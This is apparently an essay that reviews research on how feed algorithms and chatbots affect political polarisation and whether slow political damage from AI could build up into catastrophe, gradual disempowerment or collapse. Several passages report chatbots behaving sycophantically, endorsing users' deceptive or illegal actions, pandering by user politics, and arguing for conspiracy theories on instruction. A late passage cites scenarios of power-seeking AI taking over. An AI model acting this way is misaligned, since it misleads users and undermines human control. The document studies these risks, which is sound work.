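Suppose a feed ranks posts by how likely a user is to like or reply to them, and a reply counts ten times as much as a like. A calm post about the waterworks has a 5% chance of getting a like from a given user and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.01, or 0.15. A post calling the mayor's supporters crooks has a 3% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.43. Even if nobody intends it, the insulting post ranks higher despite getting fewer likes, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

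Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the same users followed. The users rated the tweets without knowing which ones the algorithm had chosen. The algorithm's tweets expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left users feeling worse about that side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Users didn't say they valued the algorithm's political tweets more than the others, so engagement was a poor guide to what they wanted.

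It is less clear that hostility itself attracts the engagement. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that hostile political posts on X (formerly Twitter) got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts got more than other posts. About a third of the political posts in their sample were hostile, so an algorithm could show users a lot of hostility just by favouring political posts.

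### Experiments on real feeds

A bad feeling about one tweet may pass in minutes. To find out whether feeds have a longer-lasting effect, researchers have to change people's feeds and observe the results.

Academics working with Meta changed some users' feeds during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their affective polarisation had not changed significantly after three months. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues kept the algorithm but reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54% to 36% (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Among 23,377 participants, none of eight measures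 of political attitudes changed detectably over three months, and the results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

This is good evidence against the popular theory that people hate the other side because they hear only from their own. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hostile posts, because the Facebook experiment reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or about one fewer a day. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the study of chronological feeds, so the ordinary feed in that comparison may have been calmer than usual.

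Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile posts directly in an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to check political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to other people's. Those who saw fewer became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Each shift roughly equals three years of the national trend.

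The margins of error nearly include zero, and the researchers measured the effect only a day after the experiment ended. Still, a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% cut. Adding hostility may have a larger effect than removing it, which Nyhan and colleagues had suggested as one reason their own experiment found no effect.

X's feed algorithm had effectively no effect on polarisation in a 2023 experiment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. They combined partisanship and affective polarisation into one index. Switching users who normally used the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved the index by −0.004 standard deviations, and switching users the other way moved it by 0.002.

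The two findings can both be right, because the browser extension targeted hostile posts and switching feeds did not. The algorithmic feed had far fewer posts from news outlets than the chronological one (11% against 27%) and more entertainment, but a similar share of political posts (50% against 47%). Someone who follows angry accounts may see many angry posts in either feed.

Switching on the algorithm did, however, make people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, though the sample was too small to be sure. If that pattern is real, the algorithm widened the gap over policy without making the two sides dislike each other more.

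The longest experiment, by Stray and colleagues, tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added articles from reliable news organisations of different political leanings. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warm towards their own party. Support for partisan violence did not change.

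| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Far fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
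| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | −0.004 (on) and 0.002 (off) standard deviations |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative algorithms | 6 months | −0.027 standard deviations; gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

Hostile posts therefore probably increase hostility, but only slightly. Ranking them lower need not ruin a platform's business. The alternative algorithms reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and increased their time on X by 0.32 minutes a day.

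### From individuals to a whole society

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of each platform's users. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that the effect on a society can be very different from the effect on such a group. They cite an experiment in which Facebook showed users which of their friends had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends. A study that only compared people who saw the message with people who didn't would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

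Something similar could happen with hostility. If only one resident of the waterworks town gets a calmer feed, the mayor's opponents will keep writing insults for everyone else. If the whole town gets one, the insults will reach fewer people and the opponents may try another approach. For this reason, Stray and colleagues expect their effects to be larger across a whole platform. But knock-on effects can also cancel out the original effect, for instance if people who liked the insults move to another platform.

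Past use is another complication, because taking away an algorithm for three months may not undo what it did over ten years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the analogy of asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. Their Spanish would hardly get worse, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing.

Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched X's algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. This would explain why turning the algorithm off didn't change people's policy views. It doesn't explain the result for affective polarisation, which didn't change when people turned the algorithm on or off.

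These arguments explain how the experiments could have missed a large effect on society, but they don't show that there was one. Hostility rose for a long time before social media, which suggests that causes other than feeds contributed a lot.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This encourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. When researchers compared 11 AI models with human advisers, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, even in some cases that involved deception or breaking the law.

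*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how sycophancy affects political views, with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. For gun control, participants first said how much they supported it and how certain they were, then talked to a randomly assigned chatbot (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). A brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought the challenging one was biased.

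The sycophantic chatbots made views more extreme mainly by presenting facts for only one side, while their validation of users explained why people enjoyed the conversations. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* also notes this distinction. A chatbot that gave the evidence on both sides could therefore perhaps stay friendly without hardening anyone's opinions.

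One-sided facts can mislead people even when every fact is true. In the experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a version of a classic puzzle, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Suppose someone sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers that go up by two", but the rule is any three rising numbers. If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example that fits the rule, the person becomes more confident in the wrong guess, whereas 3, 7, 20 would reveal the mistake. An ordinary GPT model hindered people about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic, and people who got unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often.

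The political equivalent would be someone who suspects that immigrants commit a lot of crime, asks a chatbot for examples and gets ten real ones. Nothing in the answer is false, but it doesn't show how often immigrants commit crimes or whether other people commit them more often.

United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model in which even a perfectly rational user can become certain of a false claim. As a rough illustration, suppose a user is 60% sure that an election was rigged, and assumes that each supportive reply from a chatbot is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Five such replies multiply the odds by 32, from 1.5 to 48, so the user is now 98% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies are not evidence, and the user should still be 60% sure.

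Such a spiral needs a user who keeps returning to the subject and doesn't notice that the chatbot agrees with everything they say. Most people rarely discuss politics with chatbots, and the eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion found far weaker effects in everyday use than in a single concentrated conversation. The effects of sycophancy may also be weaker in everyday use. More extreme views on gun control also don't necessarily mean more dislike of people who disagree.

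### Chatbots that correct and mediate

A chatbot can move people towards the facts by challenging their beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

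The model probably had an advantage because it could answer each person's own reasons. Someone who doubts the official account of the September 11 attacks because jet fuel burns too coolly to melt steel wants an answer to that point, and few friends or journalists have one ready.

In a 2026 study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-4o increased people's belief in conspiracy theories when researchers told it to argue for them, about as much as it reduced belief when told to argue against them. It was much less able to promote the theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

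AI can also mediate between people who disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a system called the Habermas Machine in 2024. Members of small groups in the UK each wrote down their opinion on a divisive question. The system drafted several statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. It then revised that statement in response to the members' criticisms. The groups became less divided, and participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That is only slightly better than a tie, but even matching a human mediator is useful if the software can serve thousands of groups at once.

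In an earlier experiment, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun control for online chats. In some pairs, an AI assistant suggested more polite or understanding ways for one person to phrase their messages. The partners of people who got these suggestions rated the conversations more highly and became more respectful of opposing views, but opinions on gun control didn't change. The assistant reduced ill feeling without changing the policy disagreement, which is almost the opposite of what X's algorithm may have done.

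All these participants had agreed to take part. The people most hostile to the other side are probably the least likely to sign up for mediation, and they can close a chatbot that contradicts them.

Many everyday political questions, such as when the polls close, leave little room for sycophancy. Bode and Groome report that Jonathan Nagler of New York University studied conversations with Grok and ChatGPT and found that people asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for. Most chatbots were at least 92% accurate in Kevin Greene's audit, so supporters of both parties could mostly rely on them for the same basic facts about voting, though Spanish speakers could rely on them less. But the audit covered rules that hardly anyone disputes, and a chatbot that states those rules correctly can still tell users what they want to hear about immigration.

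### Many people using the same few models

A handful of companies make the most popular models, which should narrow disagreement if each model gives everyone the same answers. Suppose two residents are at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale of support for selling the waterworks, and a chatbot moves each of them a tenth of the way towards its answer. If its answer is 50, they end up at 32 and 68, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36. The gap shrinks by the same amount if its answer is 90, because they end up at 36 and 72.

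A slanted chatbot reduces disagreement exactly as much as a balanced one. Less polarisation is not always an improvement, particularly if it comes from many people adopting the same mistaken belief.

Sycophancy would have the opposite effect. A chatbot that pushed each resident two points further the way they already leaned would move them to 28 and 72, widening the gap to 44. The result would be the same if the residents used rival chatbots whose answers were 10 and 90. People could sort themselves this way, since they tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

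Whether AI increases polarisation depends a lot on whether one model gives different people different answers. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) call this *AI Pandering* and study it by having ChatGPT and Grok talk to personas with different politics. They examine how quickly agreement develops within a conversation, and whether it carries over when the same persona later asks about something unrelated. Memory features make this carry-over more important, because a chatbot that remembers a user's politics could slant its answers from the first message.

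For now, shared models seem more likely to narrow disagreement about checkable facts, such as voting rules or the evidence for a conspiracy theory. They are more likely to widen it on questions of opinion, where a chatbot can agree with the user without saying anything false. Williams's prediction that chatbots will pull the public towards expert consensus is therefore more plausible for questions of fact than for questions of opinion.

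### The missing long-run evidence

The evidence on sycophancy and political views comes mostly from brief conversations, but the worry is about the effect of years of use. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, hypothesise that a long series of replies can gradually narrow someone's outlook even if each reply is acceptable on its own. It is hard to tell from observing ordinary users whether chatbots cause this narrowing, because people whose views are hardening for other reasons will also ask more one-sided questions and get more one-sided answers.

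An AI company could separate the two by giving randomly chosen users a less sycophantic version for a year and surveying everyone in the study about their political opponents before and after. A simple comparison would need roughly 17,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about the size Stray and colleagues found for feeds. Recruiting that many people would be expensive for a university, but they would be a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's users.

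Even that experiment would miss effects that spread from one person to another. To measure those, researchers would have to randomise whole communities, so that people used the same version as their friends and neighbours. But communities differ from one another, and there are far fewer of them than users, so a small effect would again be hard to detect.

People new to chatbots would be especially valuable to study, since chatbots have not yet had a chance to influence them. Researchers began studying social media too late. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say it is now essentially impossible to find non-users who resemble the general population, and the same is becoming more true of chatbots each year.

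## Can slow political damage grow into a catastrophe?

Most of the political effects researchers have measured are small, but they could matter a great deal if they built up for decades. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the ordinary harms of AI, including political ones, could build up until society collapses.

She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent decline. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Ord also thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable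 collapse".

Both stories can end with a sudden disaster. In the first, one extremely powerful system reaches almost every part of society and does nearly all the damage. In the second, many weaker systems each damage a different part, so the final disaster might be one that a healthier society would have survived. Kasirzadeh compares the second story to climate change, where each emission does little harm but the total does a lot.

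### How small harms could build up

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. In her account, a disturbance, such as an error in one AI system, spreads to connected systems, much as the failure of one power station can overload others. Its effects then compound, because other systems build on the error or feed it back to where it began. Finally, the whole system may cross a threshold, where a small further disturbance causes an abrupt change.

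In one of her political examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with even more surveillance. Democratic institutions weaken as this cycle repeats.

The waterworks town could go through the same steps. The forged recording of the mayor is the disturbance. It spreads when the quarrel over the sale affects the council's other business. It compounds if the council can't agree on a budget, the pipes go unrepaired, and the leaks make residents even angrier. The town has crossed a threshold when one dry summer is enough to leave it without water.

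Grey and Segerie describe a version of the process confined to the information environment, in which many small and seemingly reasonable decisions together produce so much synthetic material that it drowns out accurate information. The sceptics' evidence counts against this version, because most people return to a few familiar sources however much else is online.

A simple model shows what the accumulative hypothesis requires. The model is an invented illustration and doesn't come from Kasirzadeh, and its numbers don't describe any real society. Resilience starts at 100. Each year society loses 3 points to damage and regains 2 through repair, so

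resilience after t years = 100 − (3 − 2) × t.

Society survives a shock only if its resilience is greater than the size of the shock. If resilience is 100 today and falls by a net one point a year, it will be 60 in 40 years. A shock of 65, which society could survive today, would then cause a collapse, even though nothing dramatic happened in between.

If repair matches damage at 3 points a year, the damage doesn't accumulate, and society can survive the shock whenever it comes. So an argument that slow damage leads to catastrophe must show both that AI causes many harms and that they arrive faster than society can repair them. Small differences between the two rates matter a lot. With damage still at 3 points a year, society becomes vulnerable to the shock after 35 years if it repairs 2 points a year, but only after 70 years if it repairs 2.5.

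### A scenario set in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In her version of 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier diseases. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many people censor themselves.

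Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to cooperate, so governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Political damage plausibly makes recovery from this catastrophe much harder, though it doesn't start it. But the scenario goes far beyond today's chatbots, image generators and feeds. It includes AI that has replaced much of the workforce and AI that helps people with little expertise create new diseases, which is one of the main fears of those who put frontier capabilities first. The scenario therefore can't show that moderately capable AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

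Another problem is that the trigger, a blackout across three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society. In the model above, a shock of 110 would destroy a society with full resilience, so it would be wrong to blame the collapse on slow damage. A better test of the hypothesis would be a smaller shock, such as a pandemic or financial crisis of a kind that countries have survived before.

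### Political damage as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing AI could act as a risk factor, making catastrophes from other sources more likely or leaving people less able to respond to them. This claim is weaker than the claim that AI would cause a catastrophe itself, and it is easier to defend. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

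Slow political damage could lead to a catastrophe by making it harder to pass laws that deal with serious dangers. Ranking algorithms and the short format of social media posts may make the public more polarised and less informed, and elected representatives then become less willing to compromise. The damage could also reduce public cooperation. Quarantines and vaccination work only if enough people trust the authorities that recommend them, and misinformation damaged that trust during the COVID-19 pandemic.

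Some invented numbers show why a risk factor can matter so much. Suppose a dangerous disease has a 1% chance of appearing each year, and institutions fail to contain it 10% of the time. The yearly risk of an uncontained outbreak is

1% × 10% = 0.1%.

If distrust raises the failure rate to 20%, the yearly risk doubles to 0.2%, even though the disease is no more likely to appear. If these rates stay the same for a century, the chance of at least one uncontained outbreak is about 18% instead of about 9.5%. Weak institutions could also handle other dangers badly, so the same loss of trust might increase several risks at once.

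The result depends on how much of the change AI causes. If AI raises the failure rate only from 10% to 10.5%, the risk over a century rises from about 9.5% to about 10%. Changes to feeds had small effects on polarisation, which fits this small increase better than a larger one. But nobody has measured how AI affects institutions' ability to contain a disease, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no estimates.

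They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. If distrust raised the failure rate to 20% but AI helped scientists develop vaccines quickly enough to bring it down to 8%, AI would make people safer overall.

They tentatively think AI's effect on rivalry between countries deserves particular attention, because it could worsen five of the six sources of risk they consider. They don't single out the information environment as the greatest concern, and they call such comparisons highly uncertain.

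Under the risk-factor argument, a single lasting fall in trust would increase the danger, even if nothing got worse after that. The argument's advantage is that it doesn't depend on a threshold or on decades of accumulation.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different slow route to catastrophe. It starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff their offices and armies. Even a dictator needs police who are willing to follow orders.

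If AI could do nearly all this work more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that get most of their revenue from oil. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens, so citizens tend to have less influence over them.

Fixing one part of the problem could make another part worse. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people can still buy food, but they now depend on the government far more than it depends on them. Companies could also use their wealth from AI to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades, to protect themselves from regulation.

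This argument requires AI that can compete with people in almost every role, including work, government and companionship, whereas the accumulative hypothesis can at least start with ordinary chatbots. It doesn't require a collapse. The economy could keep growing, and people could still vote, while their choices had less and less effect.

Other writers sometimes treat accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as one idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under "gradual loss of control". It defines this much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, but models a future in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. The model doesn't include propaganda or distrust. Evidence that AI is replacing workers would support gradual disempowerment, but it wouldn't show that AI-made propaganda can bring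 down a society.

One part of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires less capable AI than the rest. They suggest that societies slowly develop cultural "antibodies" against new kinds of influence, such as spam or online radicalisation. If AI produces new kinds of influence faster than people learn to recognise them, these defences will always be out of date. As in the resilience model, the outcome depends on whether damage happens faster than repair.

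*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a smaller form of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. It counts users as disempowered if, for example, relying on a chatbot distorts their view of reality or leads them to make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs. The paper describes the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more permanent and more deeply built into society. Citizens can't opt out of an economy or a government that no longer needs people as easily as a user can stop using a chatbot that gives bad advice.

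### The comparison with social media

Social media is the closest thing to a long-running test of slow harm from widely used algorithms. Li and colleagues (October 2026) use it to work out how harm from AI might accumulate. They argue that checking individual posts or replies can miss a harmful pattern. In one study they cite, people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again, though each post might have broken no rule.

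They also draw on research into "reinforcing spirals", in which people choose content that suits their views, the content changes those views, and the changed views affect what they choose next. These spirals don't always escalate, because friends, family and other experiences can weaken them. Average effects can also hide differences between people. Among adolescents, heavier social media use went with better mood for some, worse for others, and little difference for the rest.

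Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots could strengthen such loops in four ways. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, but a chatbot can write a new answer to a user's latest objection. It can infer from the conversation why the user objected. With memory switched on, it can use that information weeks later. Because people use the same chatbot for work, shopping and personal problems, what it learns in one area can influence its advice in another.

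They call the tendency to overlook such harms "trajectory neglect". Gradual harm produces no dramatic event to report and is hard to attribute to a chatbot. It is also hard to measure, because researchers have to decide which changes count as harmful and how long to wait for them.

The direct evidence is still thin. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. But in a four-week experiment, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have been doing worse to begin with. Li and colleagues present their comparison as a source of hypotheses to test, and most of it concerns individual users, so a further step would be needed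 to get from there to institutional harm.

Sceptics can also use this comparison. Billions of people have used social media for well over a decade, yet the experiments on feeds found only small effects on hostility between political camps. Those experiments could have missed earlier damage, but they suggest that a feedback loop that should be strong in theory can turn out to be weak.

### Do the harms make each other worse?

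Many separate harms add up to a collapse only if they are very large or make each other worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives the clearest account of how harms from AI could add up this way. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

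Bales supports the second claim by arguing that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Dealing with one emergency uses up resources that another may need, as when COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people may be able to protect themselves from the damage, which would give those with the most power less reason to stop it. And if disinformation leaves people unable to agree on what is happening, they will find it harder to choose a response together.

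The last of these is the most relevant to political harm from existing AI. Courts and agencies now have to process large numbers of AI-written submissions, which is a mild example of the second.

Interaction can be almost harmless or disastrous, depending on its strength. Suppose that each round of a feedback loop causes a fixed fraction r of the harm caused by the round before. If r is less than 1,

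total harm = original harm ÷ (1 − r).

If each pass through the loop adds 20% of the harm added by the previous one (r = 0.2), the total is only a quarter more than the original harm. If r is 0.9, the total is ten times the original, and if r is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing without limit. Showing that distrust and polarisation increase each other is therefore not enough to show that the harm will become catastrophic. Researchers would also need to know how strongly each affects the other, and nobody has measured this for AI's political effects.

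Harms can also trigger responses that reduce them. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other kinds of harm. The German newspaper readers who discovered how hard it is to spot AI images responded by visiting a reliable source more often for a while.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects mainly that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. People have often resisted technologies that threatened them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so AI is unlikely to weaken all of them at the same speed. The European Union, for example, may be better placed than the United States to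 absorb a wave of job losses.

This objection is strong, though a little unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and she argues that society's ability to correct itself declines as the damage builds up. The disagreement is over whether repair gets stronger or weaker as things get worse. The resilience model shows how much the outcome depends on this. In every row of this table, society loses 3 points a year to damage.

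| How repair works | Resilience after 40 years | Result of a shock of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 60 | Collapse |
| 3 points a year | 100 | Survival |
| A tenth of all lost resilience each year | 70 | Survival |
| 3% of remaining resilience each year, after a one-off loss of 15 points | 51 | Collapse |

The third row is closer to Jedlička's view. As the damage grows, people respond more strongly, and resilience settles at about 70. The fourth row is closer to Kasirzadeh's. At full resilience, repair matches damage. But after one bad year lowers resilience by an extra 15 points, society can no longer repair damage as fast as it occurs, and the gap widens every year.

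Real societies probably do some of both. Officials who charge fees to stop a flood of AI-written submissions protect their agency but may make people trust it less. Resistance can also do damage, since an uprising against AI companies could be violent or provoke a harsh crackdown.

Jedlička admits that past recoveries don't guarantee future ones. Modern societies are the ones that survived earlier technological upheavals, so their history may make survival look easier than it was. A new technology could also create a problem that the old methods can't fix.

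### Could anyone see the threshold coming?

Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage would be too much, but she suggests that researchers could set thresholds using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring. She also leaves open what the early warning signs would be and how to calculate the combined risk.

She considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, and replies that the complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. That is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the problem because it is complicated, but it doesn't tell a government how much time it has. In the model, a society with a resilience of 95 and one with a resilience of 66 both survive a shock of 65. Surviving wouldn't reveal that the second society could barely withstand the shock.

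Ecosystems close to a threshold often take longer to recover from small disturbances, and slower recovery might also be a warning sign in politics. Researchers could measure, for example, how long the losing side takes to regain trust in elections after a defeat. But a country that elects a president every four years holds only ten such elections in 40 years, and they differ in many ways besides the condition of society. Smaller, more frequent events, such as local floods or disease outbreaks, would give researchers more data.

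Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measurements, including the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of popular content that people create. These would show whether people were losing influence, but not how close a society was to collapse.

The accumulative hypothesis is hard to prove wrong because it gives no threshold or date. After 30 calm years, a supporter could say that the damage was still building up. But parts of the hypothesis can be tested. If damage is outpacing repair, recoveries from similar shocks should get slower over time. If AI is responsible, recoveries should slow most where people are most exposed to it, after researchers allow for other differences between places.

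The claim that the harms interact is testable too. Suppose polarisation on its own delays a region's response to a flood by two days, and distrust on its own delays it by three. If regions with both problems respond five days late, the harms just add up, but a longer delay, say ten days, would mean they make each other worse. Repeated failures to find this kind of extra harm would make the claim much less credible, though they wouldn't rule it out.

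Kasirzadeh also recommends computer simulations, which would usefully force researchers to state their assumptions precisely. But the table above shows that a simulation can easily produce either collapse or survival from the same amount of damage. Finding out how repair works in real societies is harder than building a simulation.

Bales reasonably answers the demand for proof by comparing the problem to planning a space mission. Engineers study the ways a mission could fail without first proving that it will, and a possible catastrophe can deserve investigation on the same grounds. This argument justifies research into accumulative risk, but it doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is, or whether to worry about it more than about something else.

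Predictions of a decisive catastrophe are also hard to prove wrong, since the absence of one so far is weak evidence about more powerful systems. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider her hypothesis less plausible. But researchers can at least test whether a frontier model deceives people or breaks into computers, while they have no comparable test for a society's resilience.

### Would a collapse be permanent?

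Kasirzadeh argues that a civilisational collapse that began in one place could now spread everywhere, because the world is much more interconnected than it was during past collapses, which humanity survived. She gives the example of COVID-19, which started in one region and soon disrupted economies and daily life around the world.

This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would last forever. The pandemic is an awkward example because most of the disruption ended within a few years, and the same international connections helped scientists share research and vaccines. A better argument is that a global collapse, like a worldwide tyranny, would leave no outsiders to help, though their absence might only slow recovery.

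*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction and the collapse of civilisation as separate outcomes. If governments fell and people took 200 years to rebuild, the suffering would be immense, but the collapse would not be an existential catastrophe.

Bales suggests three things that might make recovery impossible. A small elite could use AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to hold on to power indefinitely. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that they could no longer take them back. Or power-seeking AI systems could take over a society too disorganised to stop them.

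All three fill the gap in the argument, but they need AI far more capable than ordinary chatbots and feeds, and Bales assumes from the start that AI will keep advancing rapidly. As in the risk-factor argument, political damage from existing systems would matter because it made these outcomes easier to bring about, for instance by leaving the public too divided to oppose a future dictator. Moderately capable AI could help cause a permanent catastrophe, but something else would probably have to make it permanent.

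Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the accumulated damage causes a catastrophe that need not be existential. Someone defending this version doesn't have to explain why nobody could ever rebuild. It would cover a pandemic that killed millions of people because they no longer believed health officials, but it still requires AI to damage that trust faster than societies can restore it.

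## Do the two concerns compete, and do they need different remedies?

Political harm and catastrophe may both deserve attention and still compete for it. In 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, critics, including Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender, complained that such warnings drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing, and accused AI companies of publishing research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also described AI-written text as a pollutant that makes trustworthy sources harder to find and trust.

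The charge soon reached leading journals and lawmakers. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

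Conversely, lawmakers who have spent a session on deepfakes may feel that they have dealt with AI and leave the most dangerous systems alone. OpenAI acted on a mild version of this concern in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks under its main safety policy and promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

Both charges are claims about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the first into two steps. Talk of extinction must lead to something, such as more investment in AI or more influence for technology executives, and that must then draw effort away from present harms. The paper doubts both steps, since ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and more investment needn't make anyone neglect present harms. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while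 offering to regulate themselves could be a distraction, but they could do that whatever danger the public was worried about.

### Headlines about extinction

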